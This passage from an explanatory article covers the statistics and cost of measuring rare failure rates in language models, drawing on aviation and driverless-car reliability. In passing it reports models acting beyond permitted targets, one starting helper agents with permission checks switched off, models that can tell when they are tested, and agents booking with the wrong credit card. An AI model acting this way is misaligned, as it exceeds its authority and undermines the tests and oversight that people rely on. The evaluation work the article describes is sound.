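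The number of trials needed rises steeply as the models' failure rates get closer. If the worse model fails 1.5 times as often as the better one, each needs 7.9 million trials, and if it fails 1.1 times as often, each needs 165 million. The 11 million trials per model calculated earlier for a 29% difference would detect it only about half the time in a test at the 5% level. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 21 million per model.

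Giving both models the same questions can reduce the number of trials needed if the models tend to fail on the same ones. In the most favourable case, the worse model fails every trial that the better one fails, and an equal number of others. The shared failures then cancel out of the comparison, and about 785,000 trials per model are enough to tell $10^{-5}$ from $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If the two models' failures are unrelated, sharing the questions reduces the number of trials by almost nothing.

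### Near-perfect safety scores

Developers publish near-perfect scores in launch announcements and in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Readers can't compute a confidence interval from such a score without knowing the number of trials. Kim and colleagues, for example, quote the 99.9441% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2-Thinking but don't give the test size. The four decimal places don't imply a large test, because one violation in 1,789 cases would give the same score. In that case, the exact 95% interval would run from 14 to about 3,100 violations per million. If the score came from 559 violations in a million cases, the interval would run from about 514 to 607 per million.

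OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, reports a test of whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond the targets they had permission to act on. Without the safeguards used in the released product, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases with these percentages. Even 20 cases would be convincing evidence of improvement, since a model with a 48% failure rate would pass all 20 only about twice in a million attempts. But with no failures in 20 cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would still be nearly 14%. It would be 3% with 100 cases and 0.3% with 1,000. If the score was rounded to a whole number, there could also have been a few failures.

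A low but nonzero rate has the same problem. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for two Anthropic models, mentions that Mythos 5.1 started helper agents with their permission checks switched off, at a rate below 0.01%, but gives no number of trials next to that figure. Supporting an upper limit of 0.01% with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials if the behaviour never occurs and about 47,000 if it occurs once.

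Whether two models appear to perform about equally also depends on the size of the test. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious requests to its coding and computer-use agents at rates comparable to those of recent Claude models. If the older models had complied with 0.5% of such requests and Mythos 5.1 with 1%, a test would need about 4,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

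None of these intervals account for differences between the test and real use. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The company advises reading its results alongside evidence that the model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, more trials of the same test will give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in the test, but not in use.

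### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers made these arguments long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for an average of $10^{10}$ hours before failing. On average, testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Either test would produce only one failure, which is far too few for a good estimate.

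They noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure shrinks to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight control, which handles at least ten inputs a second, but language models are closer to the exception. Testers can run many copies at once without waiting for users to send questions, so the cost of generating answers limits how many tests they can run.

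The target in the aircraft example is also much stricter than a limit of $10^{-5}$ per input for a language model. At ten inputs a second, $10^{-9}$ per flight is $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input, which is 3.6 billion times lower. Butler and Finelli's conclusion that testing is infeasible therefore doesn't apply to a language model with that limit.

In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They also calculated how long the driving would take a fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour.

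| Aim, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the death rate is no higher than the human rate, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Estimate a death rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Show that a death rate 20% below the human one is lower, with 80% power | 11 billion | 500 years |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, since 3 divided by $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ is about 275 million. The comparison with human drivers is optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as exactly known and unchanging. The distances are manageable for more frequent events. A fleet of the same size would need to drive 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, which would take about a month, to show that its crash rate is no higher than the human rate of 190 per 100 million miles.

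The number of years needed depends heavily on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million miles in less than six months. But a fleet of that size would normally exist only after the cars had gone on sale, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before then.

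### Evidence from before the test

All these calculations assume that the tester knows nothing about the system except the results of the run. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what such a tester should expect next. They used Bayesian inference, in which the tester starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it as results come in. For a tester who begins in complete ignorance, the probability that a system which has run for a time $t_0$ without failing will survive a further time t is

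$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

The chance of surviving for as long again is therefore 50%. For trials, this means that after 300,000 passes in a row, there is a 50% chance that the next 300,000 will also be free of failures, but only a 9% chance that the next three million will be.

Nobody builds a car or an aircraft in complete ignorance of how safe it will be, and earlier evidence can shorten the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, recalculated the 275 million miles for a company that already has some confidence in its cars. Suppose the company is confident, with probability θ, that the true rate is no higher than a goal g, which is stricter than the limit $p_0$ it has to demonstrate. To be cautious, they assume the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. All of the θ goes to a rate of exactly g, and the remaining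 1 − θ goes to a rate just above the limit. After n miles without a death, the probability that the rate is within the limit is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}.$$

If the company is 90% confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, it needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. If it is only 10% confident, it needs 476 million, more than the original 275 million. The same formula works for a language model with a failure-rate limit of $10^{-5}$ and a goal of $10^{-7}$. Prior confidence of 90% reduces the test from 300,000 trials to about 75,000, and prior confidence of 10% raises it to about 520,000. The two approaches give about the same test length when the prior confidence is about 50%.

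The reduction in testing depends on good grounds for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these grounds could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They accept that nobody can yet prove that the design of the machine-learning parts is correct. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about software in general, because developers had often made strong claims for their methods with little evidence. They also showed that a short test adds little support for a very strong claim. A tester who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, needs almost that much confidence before the test begins.

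Strong prior confidence can also increase the amount of testing needed after a failure. For a limit of $4.12 \times 10^{-9}$ deaths per mile, if one death occurs during the test, the company with 90% confidence needs 3.9 billion miles in total, while a tester who began by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. The company needs more because the cautious method assumes that its cars either meet the very strict goal or exceed the limit, and a death is much more likely if they exceed it.

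In the mailing-list discussion, Strigini defended the RAND conclusion, though he preferred to start from prior evidence (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025). He agreed that the assumption of an unchanging car on unchanging roads is usually wrong, but considered the calculation useful because a claim that fails even under such favourable assumptions is clearly too optimistic.

Developers also update language models, and results from an old version are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the tester is confident the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far an updated car would have to drive after the old version had completed its required 69 million miles. If the company were certain that the update had made the car no worse, it would not have to drive any further. With 99% confidence, the car would need about 19 million miles without a death, and with 80% confidence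 about 170 million, more than twice what the old version had needed.

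## What ten million inferences cost when the model reasons at length

Ten million trials of a small model that answers briefly cost about $1,200. Ten million trials of one of the strongest current models, with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer each time, cost about $4 million. Either run would give the same 10% standard error on a failure rate of one in 100,000, so the difference in cost comes entirely from the price per token and the number of tokens per trial.

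### The cost of one trial

Companies that sell access to language models charge different rates for input (the tokens a customer sends) and output (the tokens the model writes). OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each category by the rate for that category and adds up the results. A test of n trials therefore costs

$$C = n\,\big[K\,(t_{\text{in}}\,c_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,c_{\text{out}}) + g\big].$$

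Here K is the number of inferences per trial, $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the average numbers of input and output tokens per inference, $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token, and g is the cost of grading one trial.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 100-token question costs $0.0002 and a 10,000-token answer costs $0.10. Over ten million trials, the questions cost $2,000 and the answers cost $1 million, so a tester can ignore the input cost when questions are this short.

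The cost estimate has to use the average output length, which a few very long answers can raise a lot. OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra write up to 128,000 tokens per answer. If 99% of answers took 300 tokens and 1% reached that limit, the average would be about 1,600 tokens, and the test would cost about five times as much as if every answer took 300. A pilot run of a few thousand trials would reveal this.

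A tester could save money by lowering the token limit, but an answer cut off at the limit has usually not reached a conclusion, so the grader will mark it as a failure. Kim and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens for their school mathematics questions. If a model's real failure rate is one in 100,000 and the limit cuts off even one answer in 10,000, unfinished answers will outnumber real failures by ten to one.

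### Why cost rises with the length of the trace

A language model normally needs a separate pass for each token it writes. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10,000 passes, which must run in order because each one depends on the token before it. The question is faster to process because all of its tokens are available at the start and the model can process them together.

Prices reflect this difference. OpenAI charges five times as much for output as for input on both GPT-6.2 models, and Anthropic does the same on Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model.

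### How long current models reason

Developers let customers choose how much a model reasons, and GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, ran it at each setting on its Intelligence Index, a collection of difficult tasks in coding, science and office work. The tokens per task in this table are the company's figures for minutes per task multiplied by its figures for tokens per second.

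| Effort setting | Output tokens for the whole index | Output tokens per task | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 9,000 | 43 |
| Medium | 18.2 million | 18,000 | 52 |
| High | 25.6 million | 23,000 | 55 |
| Extra high | 32.3 million | 27,000 | 55 |
| Maximum | 54.3 million | 52,000 | 57 |

On tasks this hard, 10,000 tokens per answer is close to what a model uses at the lowest effort setting and about a fifth of what it uses at the highest. A tester can't choose the lowest setting just to save money, because the failure rate there may differ from the rate at the setting customers use. More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more reliable, either. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons.

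Easy questions take far fewer tokens. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared models available in 2025 and found that reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average for trivial questions, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" They averaged fewer than 10,000 on six competition mathematics problems, but Nous Research had left out harder problems that would have taken some models more than 30,000.

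Trace lengths also vary between models. On one of the easier competition problems, about apples on six trees, DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. gpt-oss-120b wrote in clipped phrases and rechecked its answer much less. Nous Research found that downloadable models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which could cancel out their lower price per token.

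A model with a higher price per token can also use fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but at maximum effort it used a third as many tokens on coding tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the cost per task was about the same. Budgeting a test therefore requires an estimate of token use as well as the price per token.

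Tests for rare failures often use easy questions, because models seldom get those wrong. In one example from Kim and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b-low worked out the number of blue golf balls in three short sentences before giving a wrong answer. An average of 300 tokens per answer is a reasonable assumption for questions like these.

Harder questions produce longer traces, but failures are usually more common on them. If a model fails 1% of the time, about 10,000 trials are enough for 10% precision. At 10,000 tokens per answer and $40 per million tokens, those trials cost $4,000. The cost reaches millions of dollars only when a model reasons at length and still almost never fails. This can happen when a company runs a high effort setting on every query, including the easy ones, or when the failure is a rare harmful action in the middle of a long task.

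### The bill for ten million trials and for a billion

The table shows the cost of output tokens alone for ten million trials (for 10% precision) and a billion (for 1%), at standard prices, with one inference per trial and free grading. Two of the models are cheap. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-5 nano at $0.40 per million output tokens in September 2026, and OpenAI charged $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40, the same as the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

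| Model (output price per million tokens) | 10 million trials, 300 tokens each | 1 billion trials, 300 tokens each | 10 million trials, 10,000 tokens each | 1 billion trials, 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano ($0.40) | $1,200 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $4 million |
| GPT-6 Luna ($0.50) | $1,500 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol ($10) | $30,000 | $3 million | $1 million | $100 million |
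| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 ($40) | $120,000 | $12 million | $4 million | $400 million |

The highest cost for ten million trials is more than 3,000 times the lowest, because the price per token differs by a factor of 100 and the length of the answers by a factor of 33. Costs can also be lower or higher than these. If GPT-6.2 Astra used as many tokens per answer as GPT-6 Astra did at maximum effort on the index, ten million trials would cost about $21 million.

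At a failure rate of one in 100,000, finding each failure costs $12 on average with GPT-5 nano and short answers, and $40,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 10,000-token answers. The 300,000-trial test, which only puts an upper limit on the rate, would cost $36 on the first model and $120,000 on the second.

Ordinary evaluations are much smaller. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, running GPT-6 Astra through all nine benchmarks in an earlier version of the Intelligence Index cost $3,013, and the model wrote 42 million tokens. Ten million answers of 10,000 tokens each come to 100 billion tokens, about 2,400 times as many.

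The price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol has the same index score as GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Customers who can switch models save money, but a tester measuring GPT-6 Astra's failure rate still has to run GPT-6 Astra.

### Votes, models and new versions

Each figure in the table is for one measurement of one model. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers in each trial raises the cost of ten million trials with 10,000-token answers to $16 million on GPT-6.2 Sol and $64 million on GPT-6.2 Astra.

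Comparing several models on several kinds of question multiplies the cost again. Kim and colleagues tested three models on nine templates, which makes 27 combinations. At ten million trials per combination and 16 answers per trial, that design would need 4.3 billion new answers. These would cost about $520,000 even at 300 tokens per answer and $0.40 per million tokens, and $432 million at 10,000 tokens per answer and the price of GPT-6.2 Sol. Kim and colleagues also repeated their test 100 times with stored answers to check the confidence intervals. Doing that with new answers would cost 100 times as much.

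A developer also has to decide how often to repeat the test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November 17. Repeating a $4 million test for each new version at that pace would cost nearly $20 million a year.

Testing a model while it is still in training costs even more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the research group EleutherAI saved 2,464 intermediate versions of its Pythia models so that others could study how they developed. Running even the $1,200 test on each version would cost about $3 million.

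### Grading and discounts

A program that compares two numbers can grade ten million answers for almost nothing. When the grader is a language model, each grade requires another inference. If GPT-6 Luna reads 500 tokens and writes 50 for each trial, ten million grades cost about $750. If GPT-6.2 Astra reads the same 500 tokens and writes 300, the grades cost $160,000, more than 100 times what the short answers from GPT-5 nano cost to generate. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work.

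For complicated tasks, grading can cost more than the attempt. The PaperBench benchmark asks a model to reproduce the results of a research paper. Hugging Face puts one attempt with OpenAI's o1 model at about $400 in model fees. Grading it costs $66 with the smaller o3-mini, but about $830 with o1.

Testers can reduce the model fees by accepting delays. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra in its Batch service, which processes large sets of requests when computing capacity is available. Anthropic offers the same discount on both input and output. OpenAI also lists half-price rates for the GPT-6.2 models. For those models, it takes 30% off eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window.

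At half price, the $4 million test costs $2 million, but the trace length and the choice of model affect the cost much more. Providers also steeply discount cached input, which is text they have already processed and stored. GPT-6.2 Astra's cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8. This saves almost nothing in a test with short questions and long answers, because each trial needs a newly generated answer.

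### Agent tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. At each step it receives the result of its last action and the history of the task, so it may process the same text many times, and input becomes a large part of the cost. On the current Intelligence Index, which includes many agent tasks, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort took in 1.68 billion tokens and wrote 54 million, or about 31 input tokens for each output token. Artificial Analysis calculates an average cost of $6.24 per task, of which output accounts for about $2.60. At low effort, a task cost $1.42.

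Kapoor and colleagues provide the best-documented costs. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They made 21,730 runs, where a run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The runs used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or an average of 115,000 tokens and $1.84 per run. At that average, ten million runs would cost about $18 million and a billion would cost $1.8 billion.

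No public collection of agent runs is close to this size. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 runs of 54 models from the same leaderboard. If a harmful action occurred once in 100,000 runs, that whole set would contain 0.3 cases on average. Many combinations of model and benchmark were missing from the data because agent evaluations are expensive. Running one agent on eight of the benchmarks costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

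The average of $1.84 also covers very different tasks and models. Hugging Face collected the lowest and highest costs of running one agent on each benchmark. Dividing these by the number of tasks gives a cost per run, which the table scales to ten million runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost per run | Cost of 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | $0.002 to $0.75 | $19,000 to $7.5 million |
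| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $0.02 to $5.37 | $170,000 to $54 million |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $0.04 to $11.33 | $440,000 to $113 million |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | $0.08 to $32 | $800,000 to $320 million |

Part of this range comes from the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages the steps. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, and another completed 42% for $171. Ten million runs would cost about $53 million with the first and $5.7 million with the second. Someone testing a finished product can't switch to a cheaper scaffold, because the scaffold helps determine the failure rate.

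Agents still fail many of these tasks, so measuring their ordinary accuracy doesn't take ten million runs, but measuring rare and serious mistakes can. Kapoor and colleagues found in the records of their runs that agents had sometimes booked flights with the wrong credit card. If an agent did this once in 100,000 bookings, measuring the rate with 10% precision would cost about $18 million at $1.84 a run.

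A fault in the setup can waste the whole amount. Kapoor and colleagues had spent a significant sum on one airline customer-service scaffold when they discovered that it was leaking benchmark data to the agents, and they had to discard the results. When the bill is in the millions, it is worth reading the records of a few hundred runs before paying for the rest.

### How long the test takes

At 100 tokens a second, a single copy of a model would take almost 32 years to write ten million answers of 10,000 tokens each. But the trials are independent, so a tester can run many at once. With 1,000 answers in progress, the test would take about 12 days, or about eight hours if each answer were only 300 tokens long.

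A speed of 100 tokens a second is realistic for some models but too high for others. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)* lists 102 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Grok 4.5. The company measured between 45 and 49 for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the effort setting. At 45 tokens a second, 1,000 parallel streams would need about 26 days.

Running more streams in parallel shortens the test without changing the number of tokens or the total cost. A billion trials of 10,000 tokens would take more than three years on 1,000 streams at 100 tokens a second, but about 12 days on 100,000. Time is a constraint only if the tester can't get enough computing capacity or can't pay for the tokens. There is also no reason to pay double for OpenAI's Fast mode, since running more answers in parallel has the same effect.

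Sampling until a fixed number of failures occurs also works in parallel. If 1,000 answers are in progress when the last required failure appears, the tester has paid for at most 1,000 unnecessary trials, or 0.01% of a run of ten million.

Agents take longer because each task has many steps. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort averages 19.2 minutes of writing per task on the Intelligence Index. Ten million such tasks would take 365 years one after another, or 133 days on 1,000 streams, not counting the time tools take to respond. Kapoor and colleagues built software that runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Discounts for delayed work suit agents poorly, because a single task might take 40 hours if each of 20 steps were a separate request that could wait two hours.

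Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without telling customers. If that happens partway through a test lasting several weeks, the estimated failure rate will be an average over two models. Finishing sooner by using more streams reduces this risk at no extra cost, and recording the date of every trial lets the tester check whether the failure rate changed during the test.

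## Why running every possible input once is not enough

Exhaustive evaluation means asking every question once and counting the failures. Each template of Kim and colleagues contains only about 100,000 questions, so this would take a hundredth of the trials needed to draw from a template ten million times. It removes the error that comes from sampling which questions to ask. But some sampling error remains, because a model can pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next, so one answer is only a sample of what the model does with that question.

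### How quickly inputs multiply

Exhaustive evaluation is possible only when the list of inputs is finite and fairly short. The remora template has ten names, three sea animals and three numerical settings with 20, 30 and 5 possible values, which makes

$$10 \times 3 \times 20 \times 30 \times 5 = 90{,}000$$

questions. A further blank for the day of the week would raise this to 630,000, and another for one of 50 places would raise it to 31.5 million. The juggling template has two blanks for fractions, each with 31 possible values, and these alone make 961 combinations.

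Nobody can run a model on every message that users might write. There are $10^{80}$ possible 20-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words alone, though most would be nonsense. Running every input once therefore gives the failure rate only on a set deliberately kept small.

### Variance between inputs and within them

Suppose there are N inputs, and the model fails input i with probability $p_i$. The overall failure rate p is the average of the $p_i$. The variance of one uniformly drawn trial then splits into two parts:

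$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-p)^2}_{\sigma_b^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\sigma_w^2}.$$

The between-input part, $\sigma_b^2$, is large when the model fails on some inputs much more often than others. The within-input part, $\sigma_w^2$, comes from the model giving different answers to the same input. Statisticians have long used this split, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) made it the basis for analysing language model evaluations. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

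The variance of the estimate from n uniformly sampled trials is $(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)/n$, where $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-input part and $\sigma_w^2$ is the within-input part. A full pass runs each of the N inputs exactly once, which removes the between-input part and leaves a variance of $\sigma_w^2/N$. After R passes, the variance is $\sigma_w^2/(NR)$.

Ten million uniform draws from 100,000 inputs include each input about 100 times, give or take 10. If one input always fails and the rest never do, the failure count is off by about 10% because of this between-input error. A hundred full passes would include that input exactly 100 times. Full passes are never less precise than the same total number of uniform draws, but they are much more precise only if the within-input part of the error is small.

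### One broken question or 100,000 slightly unreliable ones

The table shows five models with the same average failure rate of $10^{-5}$ on 100,000 inputs, so a full pass produces one failure on average for each model. The intraclass correlation, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, is the between-input share of the variance. When failures are rare, it nearly equals the probability that an input that has just failed will fail again when the tester repeats it.

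| How the model fails | ρ | Relative standard error of one pass | Passes needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input always fails | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Two inputs fail half the time | 0.5 | 71% | 50 |
| Ten inputs fail 10% of the time | 0.1 | 95% | 90 |
| A hundred inputs fail 1% of the time | 0.01 | 99.5% | 99 |
| Every input fails once in 100,000 tries | 0 | 100% | 100 |

In the first case, one pass gives the exact answer with 100,000 trials, compared with ten million for uniform random sampling. In the last case, one pass finds no failures 37% of the time, one failure 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. Reaching 10% precision in that case takes 100 passes, or ten million trials, which is as many as random sampling needs.

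The fourth case is surprising because running every input once hardly helps, even though all the failures come from 0.1% of the inputs. Doing so removes between-input error, but each of those hundred inputs fails so rarely that one answer gives almost no information about how often it fails.

After only one pass, a tester can't tell which row of the table applies, because a single failure is a likely result in all five. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an evaluator runs each task once, the score may be exactly right, but any confidence interval that is valid for every possible pattern of outcomes must stay wide, because the evaluator has no evidence that a second run would agree with the first.

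They address this by repeating some tasks. One design uses 1,100 runs on 880 coding tasks, running every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. The interval is narrower when fewer of the repeated tasks give different results on their two runs. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this gave narrower intervals on average than uniform sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

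Repeating randomly chosen inputs is much less useful at a failure rate of $10^{-5}$. Even if all the variation is within inputs, two answers to the same input disagree only about once in 50,000 pairs, so 220 repeats would almost certainly show no disagreement. Repeating the inputs that failed is a quicker way to estimate ρ. Suppose a full pass finds one failure, and that input then fails ten times out of ten. That input alone contributes close to $10^{-5}$ to the average failure rate. But the other 99,999 inputs have passed only once each, and their small failure rates could add as much as $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

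A pass with no failures has the same limitation. The probability of such a pass is the product of all the $(1-p_i)$, which is at most $e^{-Np}$. Setting this bound to 5% gives the rule of three again, $p \approx 3/N$, however the failures are spread. For nine combinations of model and template, Kim and colleagues found no failures among about 100,000 questions, using a majority vote over eight answers. One pass like this supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about three in 100,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes three passes without a failure, the same 300,000 trials as uniform sampling.

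### New inputs or repeated answers

With a limited budget, a tester has to choose between covering more inputs and repeating the ones already covered. Suppose the tester draws m different inputs out of N and gets r independent answers to each. The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mr}.$$

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a formula of this kind for evaluations graded by a language model. The factor $1-m/N$ shrinks the between-input part as the sample includes more of the pool, and eliminates it when $m = N$.

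The second term depends only on mr, the total number of answers, so it is the same however the tester divides them. The first term shrinks as m grows. If new inputs take no resources to obtain, the best plan is therefore to use every input in the pool once before repeating any.

Repeats are worth less than new inputs because answers to the same input tend to agree. For a pool much larger than m, the variance formula becomes

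$$\frac{p(1-p)}{mr}\,\big[1+(r-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers to each of 10,000 inputs, one input caused all the failures, so ρ was 1 and the ten million answers counted as only 10,000 independent trials. If ρ were 0.01, the design effect would be about 11 and the answers would count as about 910,000 trials. If ρ were zero, they would count as the full ten million.

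*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. The median ρ was 0.74. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. At the median ρ, the design effect for five runs is about 4, so the 495 answers from one prompt give about as much information as 124 independent ones. Even unlimited repeats would make the median model's confidence interval only 14% narrower than one run per problem would. These models failed often and the sampling temperature was low, so 0.74 is not a safe estimate of ρ for failures that occur once in 100,000 trials.

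Repeats make more sense when somebody has to write and check every new question. If a new question costs $c_p$ and an answer costs $c_g$, the most efficient number of repeats, according to Zhou and colleagues, is

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}.$$

On that benchmark, repeating questions becomes worthwhile when writing a question takes more than about 3.5 times as much effort as generating an answer. For rare failures, the best number of answers per question can be far higher. If ρ is 0.01 and writing a question takes 100 times as much effort as generating an answer, the formula gives about 100 answers per question. A template supplies new questions with no extra effort, so repeats are useful mainly for hand-written tests.

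*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so its method used its budget on new questions first and varied the wording of the prompt only after the available questions ran out.

Comparing two models on the same questions cancels out much of the variation between inputs, which can make repeats relatively more useful. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from the remaining prediction noise was typically at least twice that from data noise. Averaging several answers per question can then make a comparison much more sensitive.

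Testers don't have to repeat every input the same number of times. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running a short pilot on every question, then collecting more answers to the questions whose results varied most. This is Neyman allocation, which gives each input a share of the answers proportional to the standard deviation of its results. For the model with a hundred inputs that each fail 1% of the time, a tester who knew those inputs could run each one 99 times and reach 10% precision with 9,900 answers instead of 9.9 million.

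The pilot usually misses rare failures. An input that fails 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing all ten pilot attempts. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the rule allocates it no further attempts. A tester measuring rare failures therefore has to keep sampling the inputs that passed every pilot attempt, or find a pattern that predicts which ones will fail.

### Clustered standard errors

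Repeated answers also make the ordinary standard error too small, because its formula treats them as independent. A clustered standard error corrects this by adding up the results within each group of related answers, then measuring how much the group totals vary. When failures are rare and the groups are the same size, the standard error of the failure count is approximately the square root of the sum of each group's squared failure count.

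Suppose a tester draws 100,000 inputs from a much larger pool, runs each one ten times and finds 20 failures. If the failures come from 20 different inputs, the standard error of the count is $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5 failures or 22% of the count. If they come from two inputs that failed all ten times, the standard error is $\sqrt{10^2+10^2}$, about 14 failures or 71% of the count. The estimated failure rate is the same in both cases, but it is less certain in the second because the 20 failures come from only two independently drawn inputs.

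The same correction applies to different questions that share a source. Miller calculated it for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. For MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

Questions made from the same template also share a source. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on questions made from grade-school templates and compared ways to choose 100 questions. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with one question from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten questions from each of ten templates. The correlation between questions from one template was 0.74, so by the plain design effect, concentrating the questions should multiply the standard deviation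 by 2.8. The measured factor was 3.5, and the prediction matched it only after Qiu included the correction for drawing from a small pool.

Running every input on a list removes the between-input variance only for that list. Asking all 90,000 remora questions doesn't show how the failure rate varies across templates. Clustered standard errors can't show this either, because calculating them requires several templates. In Qiu's tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, intervals calculated by resampling whole code repositories never contained the true score when all 40 tasks came from one repository.

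Whether the variation between templates matters depends on what the tester wants to measure. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where a learner only needs to know the answers on that list. Most evaluations are meant to measure a wider ability, so their questions are only a sample of those that could test it.

### Temperature zero

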